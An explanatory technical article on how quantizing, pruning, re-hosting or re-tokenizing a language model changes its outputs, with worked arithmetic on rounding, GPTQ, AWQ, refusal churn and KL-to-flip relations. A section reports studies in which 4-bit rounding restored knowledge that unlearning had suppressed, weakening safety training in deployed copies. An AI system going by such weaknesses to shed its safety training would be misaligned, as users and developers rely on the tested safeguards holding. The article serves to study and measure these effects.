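# How Quantization, Pruning, Inference Code and Tokenizer Changes Alter a Language Model's Behavior

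## What can change while the trained model stays the same

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its behavior depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. After training, the people who run the model often change it before anyone uses it. They round the weights so that the model fits on a laptop, remove parts to make it faster, or move it to a different chip or program. Each change produces a variant, which is a copy of the model with a new number format, fewer parts, new running code or a new way of splitting text into pieces, made without the intent to change the model's behavior.

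Quantization, pruning, and changes to the inference code or tokenizer can alter a model's behavior even when the trained model stays the same. This is a practical problem because developers test a model for safety in one form and much of the public then uses it in another. It also matters for a more speculative question, which is how many of these changes an AI system's copies could go through and still count as faithful if somebody wanted the system to keep the same goals for decades or centuries.

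### From a question to a reply

Suppose someone asks a chat program, "How do I kill a Python process?" This is a harmless question about stopping a piece of software, but a cautious model might refuse to answer it because of the word "kill".

The model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, and later joins tokens back into text. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads or writes as a single unit. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The chat program also wraps the question in a template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends and may add other text. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, worked with three small open models and had to deal with two such additions. The Qwen2.5 template supplies a default system prompt,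 and the Llama 3.2 template inserts the current date. Unless someone fixes the date, the same question produces a different sequence of tokens on a different day.

Without training, an operator (whoever runs the model) can edit the template, update the tokenizer, or split the same characters into different tokens from the same vocabulary. Adding new tokens takes more work because the model needs a new row of weights for each one.

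The tokens then pass through the weights. *BUDDY* (2026), a paper on faster inference, writes the path as a chain of functions:

$h_n = F_L \circ F_{L-1} \circ \cdots \circ F_1 \circ F_{embed}(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far, and $F_{embed}$ looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each of $F_1$ to $F_L$ is one layer of the model. A layer first updates each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it, which is called attention, and then transforms each token's numbers separately. The result at the last position is $h_n$. A final function turns $h_n$ into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 logits for each token it generates.

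Operators can alter the weights in two main ways. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarse grid so that they can be stored in fewer bits. In the 4-bit copies that Kaya examined, each weight takes one of sixteen values, with a separate scale for each small group of weights. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers. For example, pruning the twelfth layer removes $F_{12}$ from the chain and feeds the output of $F_{11}$ straight into $F_{13}$, which never received such input during training.

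Next the logits become probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$p_i = \dfrac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Imagine that only three tokens could open the reply to the Python question: "You" with a logit of 2, "Sorry" with 1 and "The" with −1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 71, 26 and 3.5 percent. At 0.5 the gaps widen, to about 88, 12 and 0.2 percent.

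The engine now has to pick a token, and the settings for this step affect the output without changing the model's weights. Greedy choice, also called temperature 0, takes the token with the highest probability, so the reply always opens with "You". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 about one reply in four opens with "Sorry", and a reply that opens that way will probably go on to refuse. Other settings adjust the logits before the draw, such as a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

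The software adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the model produces a special token that ends the reply or the text reaches a length limit. *SLIM* (2026) divides the work into a prefill phase, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token, and a decode phase, in which it produces the remaining tokens one by one. To avoid recomputing everything about the earlier tokens at each decoding step, the software keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for those tokens (their "keys" and "values") that the model uses to produce the next one. An operator can also alter this cache, by rounding its contents or discarding some of them.

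*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) defines an inference engine as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model, the standard kind of language model, and generate completions. Well-known engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. An engine relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Two engines can have different kernels for the same operation and different default settings. Ollama, a popular engine for home computers, applies a mild repetition penalty unless the user turns it off, and it adds a start token to the prompt even when the user has asked it to pass the text through raw. Switching to Ollama therefore changes the input and the rule for choosing tokens, even if the weights file stays the same.

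### Why operators keep changing things

The most common reason to quantize a model is to save memory. Many developers release and evaluate their models in BF16, which uses 16 bits per weight. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes in this format, far more than a laptop or a single ordinary graphics card can hold. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 35 gigabytes, plus a little for the scales. Kaya points out that the copies on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit, that a third party often makes them with a single command, and that people usually check only their capability afterwards.

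Even after rounding, a model can be too large for most users to run themselves. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, cite the official guide for Kimi K2, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. Even with the weights at 8 bits, the smallest recommended installation for long inputs has 16 data-center GPUs. Most people who want such a model therefore rent access from hosting companies, which compete on price and speed. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that 23 of the 29 providers in a late-2025 sample offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They describe a market in which one model name can cover different quantization choices, context limits, safety wrappers and speeds.

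Operators have a further reason to save memory because the KV cache grows with every token. For Llama-3.1-405B it takes about 500 kilobytes per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 50 gigabytes on top of the weights. When many requests begin with the same text, the engine can compute the cache for that part once and share it, which cuts the cost per token by up to about 90 percent, according to *Tutti* (2026). Gordic's *Inside vLLM* lists this technique, called prefix caching, among the standard parts of a modern engine, along with processing many users' requests together and spreading one model over several GPUs.

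Hardware can change as well. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Its engineers, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), say that each platform "requires specific optimizations" and that they hold all of them to "strict equivalence standards". The code therefore differs between platforms, but the company aims for it to behave alike on all of them.

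A copy meant to keep its goals for a very long time would face all of these pressures more than once. Storing the weights is easier than keeping the model in service. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a "low-cost first step". The cost and complexity of keeping models in service grow roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives this cost and complexity as the reason the company has to retire models.

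A stored file of weights does nothing until an inference engine loads it onto a chip, and engines can fall out of maintenance. Pape and colleagues found 200 engines in January 2026, and 44 of them had gone six months without a change to their main code. Nobody has yet kept a language model running for decades, so any account of how to do it is extrapolation. But a copy that lasted that long would probably have to move to new chips and engines many times, and its keepers would be tempted at each move to make it smaller and cheaper to run.

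### What "the same model" can mean

Bit identity of the weights means that two weight files agree in every bit. This is easy to check with a hash function such as SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint from a file. Changing a single bit in practice always changes the fingerprint. Kaya identifies the original models by hash so that others can confirm they have the same files. Quantization and pruning both break bit identity. A new engine, a compressed KV cache or an edited template preserves it, which is why Wu and colleagues test what they call a "served model instance" and not the weights in isolation. An honest host can run the promised weights and still differ from the reference in its engine, its tokenization, its kernels or the way it groups requests.

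Two runs have bit-identical outputs when their results match in every bit. People usually compare the text token by token; comparing the logits is a stricter test. With sampling, two runs of the same unchanged model will often differ unless they use the same random numbers. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from choosing tokens, which can be enough to make the outputs identical on a single machine. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two unmodified models and got the same tokens every time. On a shared server, greedy decoding often isn't enough. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in the number of requests the server handles at once, which alter the order in which the chip adds numbers and so slightly change the rounded totals.

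Identical weights therefore don't guarantee identical outputs. A variant with rounded weights will also sometimes reproduce the original's reply word for word, because greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, and rounding may leave that token the same at every step.

Behavioral equivalence is the loosest standard and the hardest to pin down. It means that two variants behave alike within a stated tolerance on a stated set of inputs. Wu and colleagues start from an ideal version with no tolerance at all, in which the copy $Q$ gives every possible output the same probability as the reference $P$, for every prompt $x$ in the domain under test and in every period of service:

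$Q(\cdot \mid x) = P(\cdot \mid x)$

No finite test can establish this, as they acknowledge, because a test covers only the prompts in it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which compares unofficial resellers of well-known models with the official services, likewise warns that if its own statistical test finds no difference on one benchmark, that doesn't prove the reseller is serving the real model.

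Kaya uses a weaker standard that a test can meet. A variant counts as equivalent to the original on some rate, such as the share of harmful requests it complies with, if the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely within 5 percentage points of zero. An interval from −3 to +2 points passes, but one from −12 to +9 fails because the test was too small to rule out a large change. Both intervals include zero, so a study could report either result as "no significant difference."

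A separate dispute is whether a copy that has to preserve goals must be bit-identical to the original or only behaviorally equivalent. The answer depends partly on what the experiments find.

### Churn, net shift and goals

In most of those experiments, researchers send the same prompts to an original model and a variant, and a person or another language model labels each reply, for example as a refusal or as compliance. Researchers can count the changes in two quite different ways.

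Say that the original refuses 60 of 100 prompts. The variant complies with 5 of those 60, and it refuses 5 of the 40 prompts that the original answered. It still refuses 60 in total. Label churn, the share of prompts on which the two replies get different labels in either direction, is 10 percent. Net shift, the change in the overall rate, is zero. If 9 prompts had gone from refusal to compliance and only 1 the other way, churn would again be 10 percent, but the refusal rate would have dropped by 8 points. With $a$ prompts changing from refusal to compliance and $b$ changing from compliance to refusal, out of $n$:

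churn $= \dfrac{a+b}{n}$, and net shift in the refusal rate $= \dfrac{b-a}{n}$

Refusal rate and churn are both needed to judge a change. The refusal rate alone doesn't show that ten people got a different answer, and some of those answers may matter a great deal. But someone who looks only at churn may mistake harmless variation for a loss of safety training, since any small disturbance can switch borderline prompts from refused to answered or from answered to refused.

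The labels also cover a fairly narrow range of behavior. Researchers can observe whether a variant refuses a request, whether it gives a biased answer to a question about a social group, and which option it picks when a prompt offers several, but they can't observe a goal directly. A goal, in the ordinary sense, guides a system's choices across many situations, including long tasks in which one step depends on the last. A variant might refuse less often only because its tendency to open with "Sorry" has weakened, while whatever else guides its choices is unchanged. Conversely, Wu and colleagues caution that a hosted model can match its reference closely on short pieces of text and still fail at using tools, handling long inputs or carrying out tasks with many steps.

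This evidence is indirect. A large net shift in refusals is a good reason to doubt that a variant is a faithful copy, but finding no net shift on a few hundred short prompts is much weaker evidence that the variant kept the original model's goals.

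## How rounding a model's weights works

Most weight quantization rests on the same short piece of arithmetic, which a program applies to one small group of weights at a time, often 32 or 64 of them. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, who adapted llama.cpp to run in web browsers, give this form for most of that engine's formats:

$q_i = \text{round}\left(\dfrac{x_i - \mu}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_i = s \cdot q_i + \mu$

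Here $x_i$ is the original weight, $s$ is the scale (the distance between neighboring grid values) and $\mu$ is the offset, which sets where the grid begins. The file holds the whole number $q_i$ for each weight, plus one scale and one offset for the group. When the model runs, a kernel reconstructs $\hat{x}_i$ from these numbers, and the rounding error is $\hat{x}_i - x_i$.

With 4 bits, $q_i$ runs from 0 to 15, so the grid has 15 steps. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7. The offset is −0.8, and 15 steps of 0.1 cover the range. To round a weight of 0.234, the program subtracts the offset to get 1.034, divides by 0.1 to get 10.34, and stores 10. The restored weight is 0.1 × 10 − 0.8 = 0.2, an error of −0.034. Rounding changes each weight in this group by at most half a step, or 0.05.

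If one weight in the group is replaced with an outlier of 5.2, the range grows from 1.5 to 6, so each step grows to 0.4. The weight of 0.234 now becomes 0.4, an error of 0.166, and all the ordinary weights between −0.8 and 0.7 share five grid values. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which errors spread evenly over one step $\Delta$ and so have a variance of $\Delta^2/12$. By that formula, the outlier makes the error variance 16 times larger for the whole group. Smaller groups limit the damage because each outlier affects fewer weights, but they need more scales and offsets. Adding bits also reduces the error, since each extra bit roughly halves the step. At 8 bits, the original group would have steps of about 0.006.

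### How the common methods choose grid values

The example used the simplest method, round-to-nearest, which rounds each weight separately to make its error as small as the grid allows. But a layer multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results, so the same error matters more on a weight that is usually multiplied by a large input. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used alternatives, account for this. Both first run a small sample of text, called a calibration set, through the model and record each layer's inputs.

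Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, look for the rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that minimize

$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert_2^2$

where $W$ is a layer's table of weights and $X$ holds the recorded inputs. This is the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. The algorithm works through the table one column at a time. It rounds the weights in a column, then shifts the weights it hasn't rounded yet so that they cancel as much of the new error as possible. If it has just rounded the weight $w_q$, the shift in the remaining weights of that row is

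$\delta = -\dfrac{w_q - \text{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}} \cdot (H^{-1})_{:,q}, \qquad H = 2XX^\top$

The matrix $H$ records how the inputs vary together, which determines how well adjusting one weight can make up for the rounding error in another. For example, if two weights, 0.234 and 0.232, always receive equal inputs, only their sum, 0.466, affects the output. Round-to-nearest turns both into 0.2, for a sum of 0.4. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.2 and adds the missing 0.034 to the second, which becomes 0.266 and rounds to 0.3. The sum is now 0.5, about half as far from 0.466, even though the second weight is further from its original value. Frantar and colleagues rounded a model with 175 billion weights this way in about four hours on one GPU.

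*AWQ* (2023) protects the weights that are multiplied by large inputs. Lin, Tang and colleagues measured the damage from rounding by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a reference text better. Rounding OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1 percent of its channels in 16 bits. A channel is all the weights in a layer that multiply the same input. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights.

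Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one layer is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar benefit by rescaling. It multiplies the weights in an important channel by a factor, rounds them, and divides the channel's input by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.234 becomes 0.468, rounds to 0.5 and acts like 0.25, an error of 0.016 instead of −0.034. If the rounding step stays the same, a factor of 2 halves the error on average. Too large a factor creates new outliers and widens the step for everything else in the group. In OPT-6.7B, perplexity rose from 11.92 with a factor of 2 to 12.36 with a factor of 4. AWQ therefore searches for the factors that change the layer's output least. GPTQ also minimizes that change, but it adjusts some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others, which AWQ does not do.

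The formats in llama.cpp's GGUF files differ mainly in how they store the grid. Q4_0 has one scale for every 32 weights and no offset, while Q4_1 adds an offset. The newer Q4_K groups eight such blocks (256 weights) and rounds their scales and offsets to 6 bits. This brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation. The popular Q4_K_M mixes formats, giving some parts of the model a finer one. It averages 4.89 bits per weight for Llama-3.1-8B, according to the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool.

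That documentation also strongly recommends using an importance matrix, a file that helps preserve the most important weights more accurately during rounding. The person making the copy computes it with llama.cpp from a text of their choice, so two Q4_K_M files of the same model can contain different weights. Levine and colleagues found little formal documentation of these formats, so finding out exactly what a file contains may require reading the code.

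Floating-point formats use an uneven grid. In MXFP4, a weight can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, multiplied by a power of two that 32 weights share. With a multiplier of 1/8, the grid values near zero are 0.0625 apart, but the largest two, 0.5 and 0.75, are 0.25 apart. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.25, while 0.6 becomes 0.5, a larger error. The uneven spacing suits weights that cluster around zero. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses the same 4-bit values with groups of 16 and a finer-grained multiplier, as Modal's *block quants* page explains.

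Kaya compared several of these methods on the same small models. Each score is how much lower the copy's average log-likelihood per token was than the original model's, measured on the original's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. Higher scores mean more was lost.

| Copy | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
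| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | 0.026 | 0.104 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.138 |
| AWQ, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.080 | 0.032 | not built |
| GPTQ, groups of 64 | 4.50 | failed | 0.043 | not built |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | 0.069 | 0.221 |

AWQ did better than round-to-nearest at the same size, and MXFP4 lost the most in every model. GPTQ did slightly worse than round-to-nearest on Llama and produced an unusable copy of Qwen2.5. These results show that a smaller error in each layer's output on the calibration text doesn't guarantee a smaller loss in the finished model. They come from single builds made with one toolkit, so the ranking of methods may not hold in general.

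None of these methods is designed to preserve refusal. Round-to-nearest minimizes the error in each weight, and GPTQ and AWQ minimize the error in each layer's output on ordinary text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of standard quantization and proposes adding a term that rewards staying close to the safety-trained model and away from the model before that training. The calibration set in its tests was 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which contains little that a model would refuse. A quantized copy would still keep its refusals if its outputs were close enough to the original's on every input. But when some error is unavoidable, nothing in these methods limits that error where it would affect refusal, and experiments have found changes in refusal in some copies and none in others.

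### What happens to small changes

Developers' last corrections to a model usually change its weights only slightly. If late training moves a weight in the earlier group, with steps of 0.1, from 0.234 to 0.244, both values round to 0.2 and the change disappears from the 4-bit copy. If the same training moves another weight from 0.245 to 0.255, it crosses the rounding boundary at 0.25, so a change of 0.01 in the original becomes a change of 0.1 in the copy, from 0.2 to 0.3.

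If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, about one in ten will jump by 0.1 and the rest will stay the same. The average change is still 0.01, but it is now concentrated in a tenth of the weights. The cosine similarity between the trained change and the rounded one is $\sqrt{0.01/0.1}$, or about 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

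Small changes to the weights are more likely to be lost when the starting weights are already on the grid, as they are in a released file, because any change of less than half a step rounds back to the starting value. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* on Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-weight Nvidia model. They used a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train separately and then add to the model's own. The typical change was 1.5 percent of the gap between neighboring BF16 values. After they added the adapter to the BF16 model, the update that remained had 34 percent of the trained update's overall size and a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with it.

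The losses were larger in Nvidia's low-precision release of the same model, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Only 7 percent of the update survived, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. In a separate run, an ordinary adapter trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark gain when it was merged into the BF16 model, so even a 16-bit release can lose much of a small correction.

### Forgotten knowledge that came back

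The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from machine unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular material without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with models that had learned a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They applied six unlearning methods, four of which included a constraint to keep the model useful on related material. They then rounded the models' weights and tested how well the models could continue passages from the forgotten texts and answer questions about them.

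Models unlearned with such a constraint kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. One method cut the score for reproducing the Harry Potter text from 99.8 to 13.0. The score was 12.4 after rounding to 8 bits, but 75.6 after rounding to 4 bits. A 4-bit copy of the model before any unlearning scored 85.3, so 4-bit rounding had undone most of the unlearning. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much knowledge as round-to-nearest did.

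Zhang and colleagues also rounded a model that had never trained on the novels. Its score fell only from 14.3 to 13.6, so rounding wasn't creating the knowledge. In the unlearned model, the knowledge was still in the weights, and rounding removed whatever was suppressing it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the very small changes that unlearning methods make to avoid harming the rest of the model. Most weights round to the same values as before, so the 4-bit unlearned model is nearly the same as the 4-bit original. Rounding also restored much of the model's usefulness. With the same method on the news articles, the score on material the model was supposed to keep fell from 55.2 to 23.1 after unlearning, then rose to 45.8 after rounding, close to the 48.2 of the rounded original. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9 percent of weights had the same 4-bit value before and after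 standard unlearning. A change much smaller than a full step can survive rounding if the weight is close to a boundary, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that a change has to exceed a full step.

A later test gives more mixed support. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, trained Llama-3-8B to forget facts about invented authors and rounded only the LoRA adapter that carried the unlearning. With the simplest unlearning method, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 2.8 to 26.2 percent at 4 bits. They attribute this to the model still being close to remembering the facts, so that a small disturbance can restore them. But when they merged the adapter into the main weights before rounding to a different 4-bit format, the knowledge did not return. They also call 8-bit rounding harmless because accuracy on the forgotten facts was zero for every method. However,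 this included methods that had failed to make the model forget at full precision, which suggests that their 8-bit procedure damaged the model.

Several newer methods keep most of the unwanted knowledge from returning after rounding. Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in that knowledge. In the Harry Potter example, this lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on material the model should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that under two standard methods, fewer than 1 percent of the updated weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step. Its own method also concentrates the changes in selected layers. *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) both report forgetting that holds at 4 bits, though in *KUDA* the rounded models lost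 some general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that less of the knowledge returns under both AWQ and GPTQ.

The failure therefore occurs with methods that make very small changes to the weights, and developers can avoid it by training differently. These experiments tested memorized text and facts, not goals. If a developer corrected a model's goals with equally small changes, a 4-bit copy might lose part of the correction. Unlearning experiments can't show whether refusal training, or anything that works like a goal, depends on changes that small.

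### When the low-precision weights are the original

Developers can avoid the mismatch by including the rounding in training, which is called quantization-aware training. The software keeps a precise copy of each weight but measures the model's mistakes using rounded weights at every step. A small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the usual calculation gives no direction for adjusting it. The standard fix, called a straight-through estimator, uses the rounded model's mistakes to update the precise weights as if they hadn't been rounded. In the running example, the precise weight can drift upward from 0.234 over many steps while the model keeps using 0.2. When the precise weight passes 0.25, the model starts using 0.3, and training can respond to the effect.

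Sandha and colleagues at Abacus.AI used this approach to release two versions of Nemotron-3.5, one in BF16 and one in Nvidia's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit format. Both releases contain the same weights they used to measure mistakes during training. The BF16 version solved 69.1 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, compared with 60.7 percent for the model they started from. They had to use larger learning rates for the coarser grids. In one low-precision run that used the same learning rate for every format, none of the weights in the 4-bit parts had changed after 105 steps.

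Nvidia made its low-precision release of Nemotron-3.5 by quantization-aware distillation, which trains a rounded copy to recover the BF16 model's accuracy. That release is still a variant because there is a BF16 original to compare it with. Other models have low-precision weights from the start. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with most of its weights in MXFP4, and Levine and colleagues had to add support for that format to run the model in a browser. According to Modal, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 natively in a 4-bit floating-point format.

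For models like these, the low-precision weights are the original, and a 16-bit file is a conversion. Unpacking MXFP4 weights into BF16 loses nothing because BF16 can represent every value on the MXFP4 grid. But rounding them again to a different 4-bit grid adds error. For example, a weight of 0.375 becomes 0.4 on the evenly spaced grid with steps of 0.1. A "4-bit version" of such a model can therefore be less faithful than the developer's file, even if the two are about the same size.

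## How a small numerical error becomes a different decision

Rounding a model's weights changes every logit slightly, but the reply changes only if a different token ends up with the highest logit. That depends on the size of the error and the original gap between the top two logits. This works in much the same way whether the error comes from rounded weights, a compressed KV cache or a different kernel.

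### One choice of token

Suppose only two tokens can open the reply to the earlier question about killing a Python process: "You", with a logit of 2, and "Sorry", with a logit of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 62 and 38 percent. The margin is the gap in log-probability between the model's first and second choices. At this temperature it equals the gap between their logits, because each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant. The margin here is 0.5 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

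Suppose the logit for "You" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "Sorry", so greedy decoding picks "You". If rounding lowers "You" by 0.1 and raises "Sorry" by 0.1, the margin falls by 0.2 and the choice stays the same. The choice changes only if the margin falls by more than 0.5. An error that raises both logits equally has no effect, and an error that widens the margin can't change the choice, however large it is.

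| Fall in the margin | New margin | Probability of "You" | Greedy choice | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62.2% | You | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 57.4% | You | 0.048 | 0.0048 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 52.5% | You | 0.097 | 0.0193 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 47.5% | Sorry | 0.147 | 0.0438 |

Sampling has no such threshold, so the same three errors would raise the share of replies that open with "Sorry" from 38 percent to 43, 48 and 52 percent, respectively.

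### Measuring the change over a whole text

The last two columns of the table measure how far the probabilities have moved. To compute them for real models, researchers feed the same text to the original and the variant and record both sets of next-token probabilities at every position. This setup, known as teacher forcing, keeps an early difference from spilling over into later measurements. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the original gives token $v$ at position $t$, let $q_t(v)$ be the variant's, and let $T$ now stand for the number of positions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, defines three averages:

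$\text{KL} = \dfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \log \dfrac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$

$\text{TV} = \dfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \dfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_t(v) - q_t(v)|$

$\text{flip rate} = \dfrac{\text{number of positions where } p_t \text{ and } q_t \text{ have different top tokens}}{T}$

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. In the second row of the table, 4.8 percentage points move from "You" to "Sorry", so TV is 0.048. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is how much lower the variant's log-probability is than the original's, averaged over tokens drawn from the original. The token flip rate counts only changes in the most likely token, so it is zero in the first three rows and one in the last.

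### Why flips grow as the square root of KL

In the table, doubling the fall in the margin from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence. KL is zero when the two models agree and can never go below zero, so agreement is the bottom of a curve. Near the bottom the curve is flat, and the first term that matters is the square of the error. For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and a small change $\varepsilon$ in the margin,

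$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2$

With $p = 0.62$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ this gives 0.0047, close to the 0.0048 in the table.

Flips grow in proportion to the error itself. Suppose that 2 percent of the positions in a text have a margin below 0.1 nats. The density of margins near zero, $\rho$, is then 0.2 per nat. Errors can flip only the positions whose margins are smaller than the shift, and if the errors have no preferred direction, half of them push the wrong way to cause a flip. Writing $\Delta g$ for the change in the margin,

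$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$

An average shift of 0.1 nats would flip about 1 percent of the tokens. Because the flip rate is proportional to the error and KL divergence is proportional to the square of the error, the flip rate is proportional to the square root of KL divergence.

KL therefore overstates how much an improvement reduces flips. An extra bit per weight roughly halves the rounding error, which should halve the flips but cut KL to a quarter. Felicio found this pattern in copies of Gemma-3, a family of Google models, that had gone through quantization-aware training. Compared with ordinary rounding, their KL was 29 to 57 percent as large, while their flip rate was 55 to 77 percent as large.

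### How well the relation holds

Felicio tested it on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of alteration were round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, three ways of pruning individual weights, removal of whole layers, KV cache quantization, and random noise added to the weights. The texts included math problems, exam questions and Wikipedia passages. For a given model on a given kind of text, the nine kinds of alteration averaged within about 5.5 percent of a single curve relating flips to KL, which was close to a square root. This held up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, which covers most of the 4-bit copies. Beyond that, flips rose faster than the square root, and at 2 bits per weight nearly every token flipped.

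The height of the curve was much less stable, varying fourfold between models and texts. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over positions. If one text has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 positions, and another has a KL of 1 at one position and zero at the other 99, both average 0.01. But the square roots of KL average 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second, so the first should contain many more flips. Math solutions resemble the second text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few account for most of the divergence.

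Total variation avoids this problem because it doesn't involve averaging squares. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95 percent of the copies, so a total variation of 0.02 means that about 2 percent of first choices have changed. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8 percent of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3 percent.

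That ratio is not mathematically guaranteed to be near one, but a flip always requires at least half of the probability gap between the top two tokens to move. In the two-token example the gap is 24.5 points, so at least 12.2 points must move, and the flip occurs somewhere between 9.7 and 14.7. This rule would allow several times more flips than the copies showed. Felicio reproduced the observed ratios to within about 4 percent by adding random noise to the original models' logits, which suggests that these methods disturb a model's choices roughly as undirected noise would.

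The relation weakened on computer code. In a preregistered test of three models from outside the original study, the median ratio on code was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and slightly below the predicted range for Granite. The KL curve did worse on code, where none of eight models kept every alteration within 5.5 percent of one curve, though most of the earlier data would also have failed this strict test. FP8, a widely used 8-bit format, remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers.

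*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reports a much larger failure of total variation to predict flips. The study compressed Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and picks one of several named options. On familiar kinds of task, rounding caused 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, much as in Felicio's language models, while removing layers caused 0.07. The shortened models were far less confident but usually kept the same first choice. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 had the same effect in the earlier three-token example, where "You" lost 17 points of probability but the greedy choice didn't change. Total variation is therefore a good guide to flips in a rounded copy, but someone checking a copy with missing layers should count the flips directly.

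### Does quantization shrink margins?

The factor of one half in the flip formula assumes that errors raise margins as often as they lower them. Felicio checked this in 372 copies at positions with margins below 1 nat. The median share of shifts that lowered the margin was 50.4 percent, and no method differed noticeably from the others. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports a similar result for two models that fill in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47 percent flipped in one model and 51 percent in the other, both close to half.

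Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose a different account. As Khan and Tiwari describe it, quantization turns a margin $m$ into

$m' \approx c \cdot m + b$

with $c$ usually below one, and the fit predicts flip rates for 16 language models. If margins systematically shrink, errors would seem to have a direction after all.

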